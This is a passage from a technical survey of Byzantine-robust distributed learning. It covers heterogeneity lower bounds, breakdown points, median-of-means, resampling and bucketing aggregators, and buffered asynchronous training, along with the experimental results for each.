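A median can perform this badly. In the earlier example, half of the honest workers hold +1, half hold −1, and a Byzantine worker also sends +1. With the same quadratic losses, training with the median ends at $\theta=1$, although the honest optimum is 0. The squared gradient there and $G^2$ are both 1, so a single Byzantine worker has caused an error as large as the heterogeneity.

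### What sampling noise adds

When workers draw mini-batches and send momentum vectors, the noise variance $\sigma^2$ enters the bound. Allouah and colleagues prove that, with a suitable learning rate and momentum, a model chosen at random from the run satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal H}(\hat\theta)\rVert^2\;\le\;36\,\kappa G^2+102\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{L\Delta}{T}\Big(6\kappa+\frac1{n-f}\Big)}+\dots,$$

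where the dots stand for terms that fall at least as fast as $1/T$. (The 102 gathers several constants of the theorem and is rounded.) Momentum has made the effect of sampling noise vanish over time, at the rate $1/\sqrt T$, but the heterogeneity term is still there. Its constant has grown from 1 to 36 because the proof bounds several errors separately, which is no sign that momentum does harm.

The bracket contains the price of robustness in training time. Without Byzantine workers, averaging over the honest ones divides the noise variance by their number, which is the $1/(n-f)$. The $6\kappa$ beside it does not shrink as workers join. With 17 workers, four of them Byzantine, even the smallest possible $\kappa$ of 0.44 makes the bracket about 36 times as large as $1/13$, so the bound calls for 36 times as many rounds to reach the same noise level. Part of that factor comes from loose constants,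 but Shi, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity*, prove that the dependence itself is real. If all the server knows about its aggregator is the coefficient $\kappa$, reaching a gradient of length $\varepsilon$ above the stalling point can take on the order of

$$L\Delta\Big(\frac{\kappa\sigma^2}{\varepsilon^4}+\frac{\sigma^2}{(n-f)\,\varepsilon^4}+\frac1{\varepsilon^2}\Big)$$

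rounds of gradient computation, and the first term does not contain $n$. They also construct a method that needs no more than this, up to logarithmic factors.

Karimireddy and colleagues had earlier proved a bound of the same form, with $c\delta$ in place of $\kappa$, for aggregators whose expected squared error is at most $c\delta\rho^2$. Here $\rho^2$ limits the expected squared distance between two honest messages, and $c$ is a constant. At $\delta=0$ both extra terms disappear and the bound reduces to the ordinary rate of distributed training. Plain Krum and the medians do not meet the condition on expected squared error, because their error is nonzero even when nobody attacks.

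### Two worlds the server cannot tell apart

A better aggregator lowers $\kappa$ and with it the stalling point, but only to a limit. A worker whose updates differ sharply from the rest may be malicious, in which case the server should ignore it, or it may be honest and hold rare data, in which case the model needs its updates. Karimireddy and colleagues used this dilemma to prove that no method can pass the limit.

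Twenty workers report loss functions of a single parameter. Fifteen report $\theta^2/2$, which is lowest at 0. The other five report $\theta^2/2-2\theta$, which is lowest at 2. The server knows that up to a quarter of the workers may be Byzantine. Two situations fit what it sees:

- All 20 workers are honest. The average loss is $\theta^2/2-\theta/2$, with its optimum at 0.5. The variance of the honest gradients is 0.75 at every $\theta$.
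- The five are lying, and their true losses are irrelevant. The average loss of the honest 15 is $\theta^2/2$, with its optimum at 0. The honest workers agree exactly.

Both situations satisfy the heterogeneity assumption with $G^2=1$. Since the reports are identical, so is the model that the server returns, and it cannot be right in both:

| Model returned | Squared gradient if all are honest | Squared gradient if five lie |
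|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

The best choice is the midpoint, which leaves an error of 0.0625 in either case. Choosing one of the two optima by coin toss doubles the expected error to 0.125 in both cases.

For general values, the minority reports $\frac\mu2\theta^2-\frac{G}{\sqrt\delta}\theta$ and the majority $\frac\mu2\theta^2$. The two candidate optima lie $G\sqrt\delta/\mu$ apart, so any output is at least half that distance from one of them. Its squared gradient is then at least

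$$\frac{\delta G^2}{4},$$

and its loss exceeds the optimum by at least $\delta G^2/(8\mu)$. (The paper prints $\delta G^2/(4\mu)$ for the loss, having dropped the factor ½ of the quadratic.) The proof hands the server the complete loss functions, so neither more rounds nor larger batches nor a cleverer optimiser can lower the bound. It does assume that the reports are all the server has. In a data centre where the server itself holds the training data, other methods can overcome heterogeneity, as Karimireddy and colleagues note.

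One might object that nobody lies in the first situation, so that a server which knew the exact number of Byzantine workers could rule it out. The version of the proof by Allouah and colleagues closes this gap. In both of their situations exactly $f$ workers lie: $n-f$ workers report an optimum at 0 and $f$ report one at $z$, and the liars are either the $f$ at $z$ or another $f$ among those at 0. Choosing $z$ as far away as $G$ permits leads to

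$$\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal H}(\hat\theta)\rVert^2\ge\frac14\cdot\frac{f}{n-2f}\,G^2.$$

For 20 workers and $f=5$ this is $0.125\,G^2$, twice the earlier figure, and it grows without bound as $f$ approaches half of the workers.

The fraction $f/(n-2f)$ is also the smallest coefficient $\kappa$ any aggregator can have, so gradient descent with such an ideal aggregator would stall within a factor of four of the limit. The gap is wider for real rules. With 17 workers and $f=4$, the limit is $0.11\,G^2$, while the trimmed mean guarantees $3.9\,G^2$ and the geometric median $8.3\,G^2$. Krum and the medians need a prior step such as bucketing or nearest-neighbour mixing for their guarantees to shrink in proportion to the limit.

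Shi and colleagues prove that a better optimiser cannot, in general, make up for a poor aggregator. They consider methods that combine past gradients in almost any linear way, including momentum, and that receive the workers' messages only through an $(f,\kappa)$-robust rule. For every such method, some problem and some rule with coefficient $\kappa$ leave a squared gradient of order $\kappa G^2$. In the lower bound of Karimireddy and colleagues, the server chooses the best aggregator, and the error is of order $\delta G^2$. Shi and colleagues instead assume the worst aggregator that a given $\kappa$ allows. A particular rule may be much better than the worst one with the same $\kappa$, so their result limits only what anyone can prove from $\kappa$ alone.

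### When the disagreement vanishes at the optimum

The two-worlds argument works only if honest workers' gradients still differ at the optimum. In the first situation above, the five workers' updates would move the model up from 0.5, and the other 15 workers' updates would move it down. If a single model minimized every honest worker's loss, all their gradients would be zero there, and a Byzantine worker that kept sending a nonzero gradient would stand out.

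Karimireddy and colleagues express this with a different assumption about heterogeneity:

$$\frac1{|\mathcal H|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal H}\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}_i(\theta)-\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal H}(\theta)\rVert^2\le B^2\,\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal H}(\theta)\rVert^2.$$

Honest workers' gradients may now differ widely while the mean gradient is large, but the differences must shrink as the mean does. *Overparameterised* models, which have enough parameters to fit all workers' data at once, are expected to behave this way.

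The derivation at the start of the section needs only one change. The squared aggregation error is now at most $\kappa B^2$ times the squared gradient instead of $\kappa G^2$, so moving it to the left-hand side yields

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal H}(\theta_{t-1})\rVert^2\le\frac{2L\,\Delta}{(1-\kappa B^2)\,T}.$$

If $\kappa B^2<1$, the gradient goes to zero despite the Byzantine workers. For this to happen, the aggregator must become more accurate as the honest messages get closer together, without being given the distance between them. Centred clipping with a fixed radius does not have this property.

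Karimireddy and colleagues proved the result for mini-batches and momentum, under the stricter condition

$$B^2<\frac1{60\,c\,\delta}.$$

With a tenth of the workers Byzantine and $c=1$, this means $B^2<0.17$. The smallest constant they prove for any of their aggregators is $c=16$, for the geometric median after bucketing, which lowers the threshold to about 0.01. The typical distance of an honest gradient from the mean would then have to be at most about a tenth of the mean's length. The condition $\kappa B^2<1$ is far milder, allowing $B^2$ up to 8 with an ideal aggregator and the same tenth of Byzantine workers. Most of the difference between 0.01 and 8 thus comes from the proof technique and the aggregator's constant.

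Even 8 can be too small when workers hold different classes. In the earlier example of the weight that detects sevens, the honest variance is 0.076 and the squared mean is 0.0052, a ratio of about 15. This is a single weight in an untrained model, and the ratio for a whole network could be different. But the theorem requires the bound at every $\theta$, and $B^2$ may be large earlier in training even for a model that can eventually fit all the data.

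The evidence that larger networks help comes from one experiment in the appendix of the bucketing paper. Karimireddy and colleagues widened the layers of their MNIST convolutional network by increasing factors. They trained each version on data split by class, with 20 workers, three of them Byzantine, using the geometric median for 3,000 rounds without momentum. The wider networks reached a lower training loss and had a lower measured $B^2$.

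This evidence supports the direction of the effect but little more, because it covers only one architecture and one aggregator on an easy dataset. Karimireddy and colleagues show the values of $B^2$ only in a plot and do not compare them with the threshold in their theorem. That threshold is 0.11 for three Byzantine workers in 20, even if $c=1$. Widening the model also cannot help when workers' data contradict one another, for example when two hospitals label the same kind of scan differently, because no model can fit both sets of labels.

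Karimireddy and colleagues also prove a version with $G^2+B^2\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal H}(\theta)\rVert^2$ on the right-hand side of the assumption. They remark that the restriction on $B^2$ matters little in practice because a smaller $B^2$ and a larger $G^2$ can cover the same range of models. That is true, but the larger $G^2$ reintroduces the error that does not vanish.

### A breakdown point below one half

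The combined assumption is the subject of Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*. They start from the observation that a finite $G$ often does not exist. In one of the simplest regression problems, two honest workers have the losses $\theta^2/2$ and a constant. Their gradients are $\theta$ and 0, and the variance is $\theta^2/4$, which exceeds any fixed $G^2$ once $\theta$ is large enough. They therefore assume *(G, B)-gradient dissimilarity*:

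$$\frac1{|\mathcal H|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal H}\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}_i(\theta)-\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal H}(\theta)\rVert^2\le G^2+B^2\,\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal H}(\theta)\rVert^2.$$

$G$ measures the disagreement that remains at the optimum, and $B$ measures the disagreement that grows with distance from it. In the example, $G=0$ and $B=1$ are enough.

A positive $B$ has a consequence that $G$ alone does not. The classical limit for Byzantine workers is one half, but under this assumption no algorithm can guarantee any finite error unless

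$$\frac fn<\frac1{2+B^2}.$$

An example with twelve workers shows why. Three have the loss $(\theta-z)^2/2$, three have $\theta^2/2$, and the other six have constant losses because their data do not involve this parameter. The server is given the number of Byzantine workers, three, but not their identities. The honest optimum is $z$ if the second group of three is Byzantine and 0 if the first group is. The six workers with constant losses are honest in both cases, so they do not help the server distinguish the two.

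This is fatal because the assumption does not limit $z$. If the second group is lying, three of the nine honest gradients are $\theta-z$ and six are zero. Their mean is $(\theta-z)/3$ and their variance is $2(\theta-z)^2/9$, twice the squared mean. The other case has the same ratio. Both cases therefore satisfy the assumption with $B^2=2$ and $G=0$, whether $z$ is 1 or 1,000,000, and the server's answer can be wrong by at least half of $z$. In general, with $n-2f$ indifferent workers, the ratio is $(n-2f)/f$, which equals $B^2$ exactly when $f/n=1/(2+B^2)$.

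In the example, every honest gradient is zero at the honest optimum, which is what overparameterisation is supposed to provide. Protecting training also requires a limit on $B$, although not one as strict as $1/(60c\delta)$.

The full proof replaces the constant losses by nearly flat ones, which also covers problems with $G>0$. Below the breakdown point, Allouah and colleagues obtain a lower bound on the excess loss of

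$$\frac1{8\mu}\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\,G^2,$$

or, for the squared gradient, $\frac14\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\,G^2$. At $B=0$ this is the two-worlds bound again. The table shows how quickly it rises for 17 workers, four of them Byzantine.

| $B^2$ | Byzantine fraction must stay below | Least squared gradient, $n=17$, $f=4$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | $0.11\,G^2$ |
| 1 | 1/3 | $0.20\,G^2$ |
| 2 | 1/4 | $1.0\,G^2$ |
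| 3 | 1/5 | no finite guarantee |

Robust gradient descent comes close to this limit. Its average squared gradient is at most

$$\frac{\kappa G^2}{1-\kappa B^2}+\frac{2L\,\Delta}{(1-\kappa B^2)\,T},$$

provided that $\kappa B^2<1$. With the ideal coefficient $\kappa=f/(n-2f)$, this condition turns into $f/n<1/(2+B^2)$, so the breakdown point is exact. No known aggregator attains that coefficient. Nearest-neighbour mixing attains its order of magnitude, which gives the right order of error but tolerates fewer Byzantine workers than the limit allows. The factor $1-\kappa B^2$ in the second term also means slower training, and whether any method could avoid the slowdown is an open question.

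For convex losses, the assumption holds with $B^2=2L_{\max}/\mu-1$, where $L_{\max}$ is the largest smoothness constant of any worker's loss and $\mu$ is a lower bound on the curvature of the average loss. If $L_{\max}/\mu$ is only 10, then $B^2=19$, and the guarantees cover only fractions of Byzantine workers below 5%. The true $B$ may be smaller than the formula's, so this limit is a better indication of how cautious the guarantees are than of when training will fail.

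Experiments can show how early training fails in practice. Allouah and colleagues trained a logistic regression model on MNIST with ten honest workers, each holding a single class, and between one and nine Byzantine workers that flipped signs. They combined nearest-neighbour mixing with Krum, the trimmed mean and both medians. All four combinations failed once there were four Byzantine workers instead of three, which raised the Byzantine fraction above a quarter. The new limit can explain this if $B^2$ is about 2, whereas the old limit of one half cannot. But the experiment does not establish that value, because tight values of $G$ and $B$ are hard to compute and the paper only approximates them with a heuristic. The failures may also stem partly from the aggregators, whose coefficients are larger than the ideal one.

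On the same task, they compared the error bound under the combined assumption with the bound that uses $G$ alone, which was so much larger that it was useless. For least-squares regression, where they could compute the constants exactly, they compared the predicted and measured errors with 20 honest workers and up to 19 Byzantine ones. The two curves had a similar shape on a logarithmic scale. When more than a quarter of the workers were Byzantine, the predicted error exceeded the loss of the untrained model, so the bound was no longer informative.

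### How heterogeneity behaves along the way

All these theorems take $G$ and $B$ as given. The actual disagreement among gradients depends on the current model, so it may rise or fall during training. Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026) derive this disagreement for a case simple enough to calculate in *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression*.

In the linear model, each honest worker $i$ has its own true parameters $\theta_i^\star$, which determine its labels up to random noise. The input coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance one. Each worker draws $\tau$ fresh samples in every round. With unlimited samples, worker $i$'s gradient would be $2(\theta-\theta_i^\star)$. The gradients of workers $i$ and $j$ would then differ by $2(\theta_j^\star-\theta_i^\star)$, which does not depend on the current model $\theta$, so the heterogeneity stays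 the same throughout training.

Finite samples add two further parts. One comes from label noise and falls as $1/\tau$. The other arises because each worker's sample has slightly different correlations between its inputs, so that workers respond differently to the same error in the model. This part grows with the squared gradient, as the $B^2$ term does, but its coefficient also falls as $1/\tau$. Averaged over the run, the heterogeneity is thus at most of the order of

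$$\underbrace{\frac1{|\mathcal H|^2}\sum_{i,j\in\mathcal H}\lVert\theta_i^\star-\theta_j^\star\rVert^2}_{\text{different true models}}\;+\;\underbrace{\frac{\text{label noise}}{\tau}}_{\text{finite samples}}\;+\;O\Big(\frac1\tau\Big)\cdot\big(\text{mean squared gradient}\big).$$

The condition $\kappa B^2<1$ then sets a minimum batch size. For any fixed $\kappa$, enough fresh samples per round make the last term harmless, and the tolerable Byzantine fraction rises back to one half. The final error still includes the differences between the true models, multiplied by $\kappa$.

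This is consistent with the breakdown point of $1/(2+B^2)$. The hard cases for that limit combine workers with steep losses and workers with flat ones. Toso and colleagues exclude these cases by giving every worker's inputs the same covariance, so all their losses have the same curvature.

They extend the argument to nonlinear models, but under assumptions that few neural networks in this field would meet. All honest workers must draw their inputs from the same distribution, whereas in the usual MNIST experiments one worker sees only sevens and another only threes. The required batch size grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so a network with a million parameters needs a very large fresh batch from every worker in every round. Real workers reuse a fixed dataset, a case Toso and colleagues leave to future work. The argument is theoretical, with no measurements from network training.

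Classification may well behave differently from their regression model. If workers hold different classes but their labels don't conflict, a sufficiently large network can fit every image, and each worker's gradient shrinks as its own predictions improve. Heterogeneity would then fade late in training, as the $B^2$ assumption implies. If workers' labels follow different rules, as in the regression model, heterogeneity persists. The drop in $B^2$ that Karimireddy and colleagues measured in wider networks fits the first case, but $B^2$ concerns the ratio of disagreement to mean gradient, which can stay high even while both shrink.

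## Resampling and bucketing

The server can reduce the error of Krum and the medians without changing the rules. It averages small random groups of messages and gives the aggregator these averages instead. If a group contains one worker that holds sevens and one that holds threes, its average resembles the whole population more than either message does, so the averages lie closer together than the messages. However, one Byzantine message corrupts the average of its whole group.

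### Median of means

This trade-off is older than federated learning. In their survey *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (2019), Gábor Lugosi and Shahar Mendelson describe the *median-of-means* estimator, which splits the observations into $k$ groups of roughly equal size, computes the mean of each group and returns the median of the $k$ means. For example, if nine readings are split into the groups (4, 6, 5), (5, 7, 3) and (900, 4, 5), the group means are 5, 5 and 303. Their median is 5, whereas the plain average of the nine readings is about 104. In *Loss minimization and parameter estimation with heavy tails* (2013), Daniel Hsu and Sivan Sabato trace a similar technique to a 1983 book by Nemirovsky and Yudin.

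The 900 would not have distorted an ordinary median either, but the median of group means estimates the mean better when the data are skewed. For the density $3/x^4$ from the earlier example, the median is about 1.26 and the mean is 1.5. The mean of 100 such observations has a standard deviation of about 0.09, and the median of any distribution lies within one standard deviation of its mean. The median of many such group means therefore converges to a value within about 0.09 of 1.5.

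If $N$ observations with variance $V$ are split into $k$ equal groups, each group's mean has variance $kV/N$, and by Chebyshev's inequality it lies within $\sqrt{6kV/N}$ of the true mean with probability at least 5/6. The median of the group means can lie outside this range only if at least half of the means do, and the probability of that decreases exponentially with $k$. More groups thus make a large error less likely, but each group is smaller and its mean less precise.

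For vectors, the geometric median can replace the ordinary median. Minsker and Strawn (2023), in *The Geometric Median and Applications to Robust Mean Estimation*, describe median-of-means as a "majority vote" among several independent estimates. They note that the geometric version does not reach the best possible error bounds in high dimensions.

This assumes that the observations come from one distribution, in which case any grouping works. Workers with different data are not interchangeable, so the server has to group them at random.

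### Resampling

He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Resampling*, applied the idea to robust training. Their paper is the first version of the bucketing paper, which the same three authors later revised and renamed. In each round, the server does the following:

1. It makes $s$ copies of each of the $n$ messages.
2. It shuffles the $sn$ copies and deals them into $n$ groups of $s$.
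3. It averages each group and passes the $n$ averages to the robust aggregator.

When nobody attacks, each average is an unbiased estimate of the messages' mean, and its variance is $(n-1)/(sn-1)$ times that of the messages, or roughly $1/s$. With ten workers and $s=2$, the factor is 0.47. The $f$ Byzantine workers have $sf$ copies in total, so they can corrupt at most $sf$ of the $n$ averages.

This limit holds because each message is copied a fixed number of times. With ten workers, two of them Byzantine, and $s=2$, at most four of the ten averages can contain a Byzantine message. He and colleagues also considered drawing each group independently, with no cap on how often a message may appear. Each average is then free of Byzantine messages with probability $0.8^2=0.64$, and in about 27% of rounds at least half of the ten averages contain one. A single such round can wreck the model if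 the forged vectors are very large.

Early experiments with resampling suggest that its benefit comes from more than averaging two messages. Krum with resampling at $s=2$ returns the average of two messages, as does MultiKrum with $m=2$, which averages the two with the best Krum scores. On MNIST split by class among eight honest workers, MultiKrum did better than Krum, but Krum with resampling did better still. MultiKrum's two messages both come from the middle of the cloud of messages, whereas resampling pairs workers regardless of where their messages lie.

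Reshuffling the groups every round also helps. A 2017 method by Chen, Su and Xu sorts the workers into groups once, before training starts. In experiments by He and colleagues, Krum with fixed groups did better than plain Krum but worse than Krum with resampling. A fixed group's data covers the same few classes throughout training, so a group with an unusual mixture remains an outlier. Reshuffling gives its members new partners in the next round.

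Another experiment used real images in a version of the ±1 example. Half of the honest workers shared one dataset, the other half shared another, and the Byzantine workers copied a worker from the first half. Accuracy with the coordinate-wise and geometric medians fell to around 50%. Resampling restored it to the level the same rules reached on identically distributed data.

The theory in this first version was weaker than the experiments. He and colleagues proved that training with resampled Krum converges to a point with zero gradient if $2sf+3\le n$. But they assumed that the honest workers' disagreement is always small compared with the mean gradient, so it vanishes at the optimum and the two-worlds limit does not apply. Their main test of five attacks also fell just outside the theorem, because it used ten workers, two of them Byzantine, with $s=2$, which makes $2sf+3=11$ larger than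 $n=10$.

### The bucketing algorithm

The revised paper makes no copies. Given a bucket size $s$ and any robust aggregator, the server

1. puts the $n$ messages in a random order;
2. cuts this order into $\lceil n/s\rceil$ consecutive *buckets* of $s$ messages, the last of which may be smaller;
3. averages the messages in each bucket;
4. applies the robust aggregator to the averages.

It draws a new order in every round. The workers do nothing differently and need not know that the server uses buckets.

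Bucketing reduces the median's error in the earlier example of 21 honest workers, eleven with +1 and ten with −1. Their mean is $1/21$, but the median is +1, a squared error of 0.91. Shuffling the workers into buckets of three gives seven averages, each equal to −1, −1/3, 1/3 or 1. The median of these averages can be 1 only if at least four buckets consist entirely of +1, which would take twelve such workers. It cannot be −1 for the same reason. Every shuffle therefore gives a median of 1/3 or −1/3, and the squared error is at most 0.15.

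Bucketing and resampling offer nearly the same protection. Byzantine messages can enter at most $sf$ of the $n$ averages under resampling and at most $f$ of the $n/s$ averages under bucketing, which is the same fraction. With 20 honest workers and $s=2$, resampling reduces the variance to 49% of its original value and bucketing to 47%. Karimireddy and colleagues compared the two directly and found almost the same convergence. They switched to bucketing because it leaves the aggregator with only $n/s$ vectors instead of $n$. At $s=2$, this halves the computation for the medians and cuts it to about a quarter for Krum, which compares every pair of vectors.

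### What averaging gains and what it costs

The central lemma of the bucketing paper makes the trade precise. Suppose that at most a fraction $\delta$ of the messages are Byzantine, that the expected squared distance between any two honest messages is at most $\rho^2$, and that $s$ divides $n$. Call a bucket clean if all its messages are honest, and write $y$ and $y'$ for the averages of two clean buckets. Then:

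- at most a fraction $s\delta$ of the buckets are not clean;
- the expected value of $y$ is the honest mean;
- $\mathbb{E}\lVert y-y'\rVert^2\le\rho^2/s$.

The first claim holds because each of the $\delta n$ Byzantine messages lands in exactly one of the $n/s$ buckets. The second follows from the shuffle, which makes every honest message equally likely to occupy any given place in a clean bucket.

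Karimireddy and colleagues do not spell out the argument for the third claim, but it is short. Let one clean bucket contain the messages $a_1,\dots,a_s$ and the other $b_1,\dots,b_s$, and pair them off with $D_k=a_k-b_k$. The difference between the two averages is the average of these $s$ differences, so

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert y-y'\rVert^2=\frac1{s^2}\Big(\sum_{k}\mathbb{E}\lVert D_k\rVert^2+\sum_{k\ne l}\mathbb{E}\,D_k^{\top}D_l\Big).$$

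Every term in the second sum is zero because a shuffle that exchanges $a_l$ and $b_l$ is as likely as the original and reverses the sign of $D_l$ without changing $D_k$. The first sum has $s$ terms of at most $\rho^2$ each, which leaves a bound of $\rho^2/s$.

The argument applies whatever the reason honest messages differ, so bucketing reduces both heterogeneity and sampling noise, whereas momentum reduces only the noise. However, this reduction holds in expectation over the random shuffle, and an unlucky order can leave the bucket averages far apart. Allouah and colleagues criticise the method for this weakness.

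### Choosing the bucket size

Larger buckets bring the clean averages closer together but leave fewer of them. To decide how far to go, Karimireddy and colleagues first define what they want from an aggregator. A rule $F$ is a *$(\delta_{\max},c)$-agnostic robust aggregator* if, for every Byzantine fraction $\delta\le\delta_{\max}<1/2$ and every $\rho$,

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert F(x_1,\dots,x_n)-\bar x\rVert^2\le c\,\delta\rho^2,$$

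where $\bar x$ is the honest mean. "Agnostic" means that the rule may use $\delta$ but not $\rho^2$. When nobody attacks, it must return the exact mean. When all honest workers agree, it must return their common value.

The aggregator may not use $\rho^2$ as a setting because it would need a new value in every round. The distance between honest messages changes during training, and under the assumption with a $B^2$ term it depends on the true gradient, which the server does not know.

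The agnostic definition is close to $(f,\kappa)$-robustness. Allouah and colleagues proved that any rule whose $\kappa$ is of order $f/n$ also satisfies the agnostic definition. The reverse need not hold, because the agnostic definition limits only the expected error, which for bucketing is averaged over the random shuffle.

The medians already have an error of at most some constant $C$ times the variance of their clean inputs, as long as those inputs are a clear majority. Bucketing turns this into an error proportional to $\delta$. The server picks the largest bucket size that keeps the share of spoiled buckets within what the rule can tolerate,

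$$s=\Big\lfloor\frac{\delta_{\max}}{\delta}\Big\rfloor .$$

Ignoring the rounding, the lemma then gives

$$\text{squared error}\;\le\; C\cdot\frac{\rho^2}{s}\;=\;\frac{C}{\delta_{\max}}\,\delta\rho^2 .$$

Rounding $s$ down can lose up to a factor of two. With $\delta=0$, the server puts all messages in one bucket and recovers the plain average.

The theorem in the bucketing paper does this for three aggregation rules. In the table, $\nu$ is the margin between $\delta_{\max}$ and its upper limit. A smaller $\nu$ allows larger buckets but increases the constant.

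| Rule after bucketing | $\delta_{\max}$ | Printed $c$ | Smallest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | $1/4-\nu$ | $\frac{4}{3\nu(1/4-\nu)}$ | about 85 |
| Geometric median | $1/2-\nu$ | $\frac{1}{\nu(1/2-\nu)}$ | 16 |
| Coordinate-wise median | $1/2-\nu$ | $\frac{d}{\nu(1/2-\nu)}$ | $16d$ |

The proof for the geometric median uses the fact that the median has the smallest total distance to all bucket averages, so its total cannot exceed the honest mean's. If the median were far from the honest mean, it would also be far from most clean averages, and being closer to the few spoiled ones could not offset that. With $g$ clean and $b$ spoiled buckets, the median's distance from the honest mean is therefore at most $2g/(g-b)$ times the average distance of the clean averages from that mean.

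The last line of the printed proof omits a factor of $1/\nu$. Restoring it raises the smallest constant for the geometric median from 16, the value used in the previous section, to 54. But the same argument gives about 18 if one uses the actual share of clean buckets and the fact that an average lies closer to the honest mean than to another average.

Later work improved the other two rows more. The factor $d$ for the coordinate-wise median would make the guarantee worthless for a network with millions of parameters. It arises because the proof bounds each coordinate's squared error by that of the whole vector, then sums over all $d$ coordinates. Allouah and colleagues instead bounded each coordinate's error in terms of the variance in that coordinate. These variances sum to the variance of the whole vector, so the factor disappears. Their proof for Krum holds for any Byzantine minority,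 which suggests that the limit of one quarter comes from the earlier proof and not from Krum itself.

Bucketing can help more when Byzantine workers are rarer. If they make up 1% of the total, the medians can tolerate buckets of up to 49. At 10% the limit is four, and at 20% it is two. From 25% upwards, Byzantine workers could corrupt half of the averages even with buckets of two, so the theorem allows only $s=1$, which means no bucketing. The server must also choose $s$ without knowing the true $\delta$. If it overestimates $\delta$, it uses smaller buckets than necessary, which makes the error larger. If it underestimates $\delta$, Byzantine messages may reach most of the buckets, and the guarantee no longer holds.

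### Experiments with buckets of two

Karimireddy and colleagues used $s=2$ in most of their experiments, even where the theorem allowed a larger value. They first repeated, with bucketing, the two earlier MNIST experiments on data split by class. One had very uneven class sizes and no attackers, and the other used the mimic attack. The table gives test accuracy with bucketing, in per cent, and the change from the same rule without bucketing, in percentage points.

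| Aggregator | No attackers | Change | Mimic attack | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 93.3 | +3.4 | 53.2 | +15.9 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 95.6 | +15.2 | 78.6 | +14.3 |
| Geometric median | 97.3 | +14.7 | 91.2 | +12.3 |

Every rule improved, but none matched the plain average, which reached 98.8% without attackers and 92.7% under mimic. In the first experiment, a model that recognises only the four most common classes would score about 94%, and one that recognises the five most common would score about 97%. By that measure, the model trained with the geometric median went from recognising two or three classes to about five, and it probably still missed the rarest ones. Under the theorem, the server should have used a single bucket in that experiment because there were no attackers, but a real server could not know that.

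Krum still performed poorly under the mimic attack, and the theorem's guarantee does not apply here. With a fifth of the workers Byzantine and buckets of two, up to 40% of the averages can contain a forged message, well above the quarter that the proof for Krum allows. The copied messages may explain the poor performance. The five attackers and their target send six identical messages, and about 43% of random pairs contain at least one of them. If all other messages are about equally far apart, the squared distance between two averages that share the copied message is only half that between two averages with nothing in common. Krum favours tight clusters, so it would still tend to pick the copied worker's data.

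Bucketing made Krum's choices more even. In the run described earlier, plain Krum chose a worker with flipped labels almost every time, but its selections spread more widely once the server averaged messages in pairs. Resampling had the same effect in earlier experiments with eight honest workers and no attack. However, Krum still chooses only one bucket per round, so with $s=2$ each update reflects at most two workers. If each worker holds only one class, the update reflects at most two of the ten classes.

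Karimireddy and colleagues ran a broader comparison with 25 workers, five of them Byzantine, and five attacks: bit flipping, label flipping, mimic, inner-product manipulation and ALIE. They tested Krum, both medians and centred clipping, with and without bucketing and worker momentum. Bucketing improved almost every rule under every attack. The benefit of using both measures was clearest against inner-product manipulation and ALIE, where momentum alone was not enough when workers held different classes, but the combination was much more effective.

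The choice of $s=2$ rests partly on a study with 53 workers that tested centred clipping against inner-product manipulation. Larger buckets made training converge faster, but buckets of two were sufficient. With $s$ fixed at 2, training still went well as the Byzantine fraction approached a quarter, where attackers could in principle contaminate almost half of the buckets. For example, twelve attackers among 53 workers could contaminate 12 of 27 buckets, and on average would contaminate about 11, because two attackers rarely share a bucket. The study tested only one rule and one attack, so it does not show that $s=2$ is equally safe for Krum or against a stronger attack.

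### The recommended rule and its missing radius

For practical use, Karimireddy and colleagues recommend centred clipping with buckets of two and worker momentum, because this combination did best overall in their experiments. The recommendation fits poorly with their theory, since centred clipping with a fixed radius $\tau$ is not agnostic and does not appear in the bucketing theorem.

The experiments used a clipping radius of $\tau=10$ without momentum, multiplied it by $1/(1-\beta)$ when workers used momentum with parameter $\beta$, and did not adjust it to each attack. This worked on MNIST, but it is a rule of thumb for one task. A radius would be hard to calculate because the bound on $\rho^2$ in the convergence proof contains, besides the sampling noise and $G^2$, a weighted sum of the squared gradients of all earlier rounds, multiplied by $B^2$. As training progresses and the gradients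 shrink, a radius that suited the first rounds may become too large and let an attacker push harder than necessary. A radius that is too small at the start shortens honest messages and slows training. Bucketing also changes the appropriate radius, because averages of $s$ messages lie closer together by a factor of about $\sqrt s$.

They call developing a clipping method that adapts its radius, and proving that it works, a very important open problem. When no suitable radius is known, they suggest the geometric median with bucketing and momentum, which has no radius to set and came close to the best results.

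### Buffers for workers that do not wait

*Buffered Asynchronous SGD for Byzantine Learning* (Yang and Li, 2020) uses a similar grouping step for asynchronous training. In the synchronous rounds described so far, the server waits for every worker, so one slow worker delays them all. In asynchronous training, the server normally updates the model whenever a gradient arrives. It then has nothing to compare that gradient with, and a Byzantine worker can gain influence by sending more often. Yang and Li instead let the server collect gradients in $B$ buffers. Worker $i$ always writes to buffer $i \bmod B$, which stores the running average of the gradients it has received. Once every buffer contains at least one gradient, the server applies a robust aggregator to the $B$ averages, updates the model and empties the buffers. Workers never wait, because the server answers each message immediately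 with the latest model.

Training would stop if all the workers assigned to one buffer went offline. The server therefore keeps a timer, and if no update happens for a set number of seconds, it empties all buffers and redistributes the active workers among them. Choosing the number of buffers involves the same compromise as choosing the bucket size. Byzantine workers can reach half of the buffers if there are too few, but updates become rare and accuracy falls if there are too many. For the median, Yang and Li suggest $B=2f+1$.

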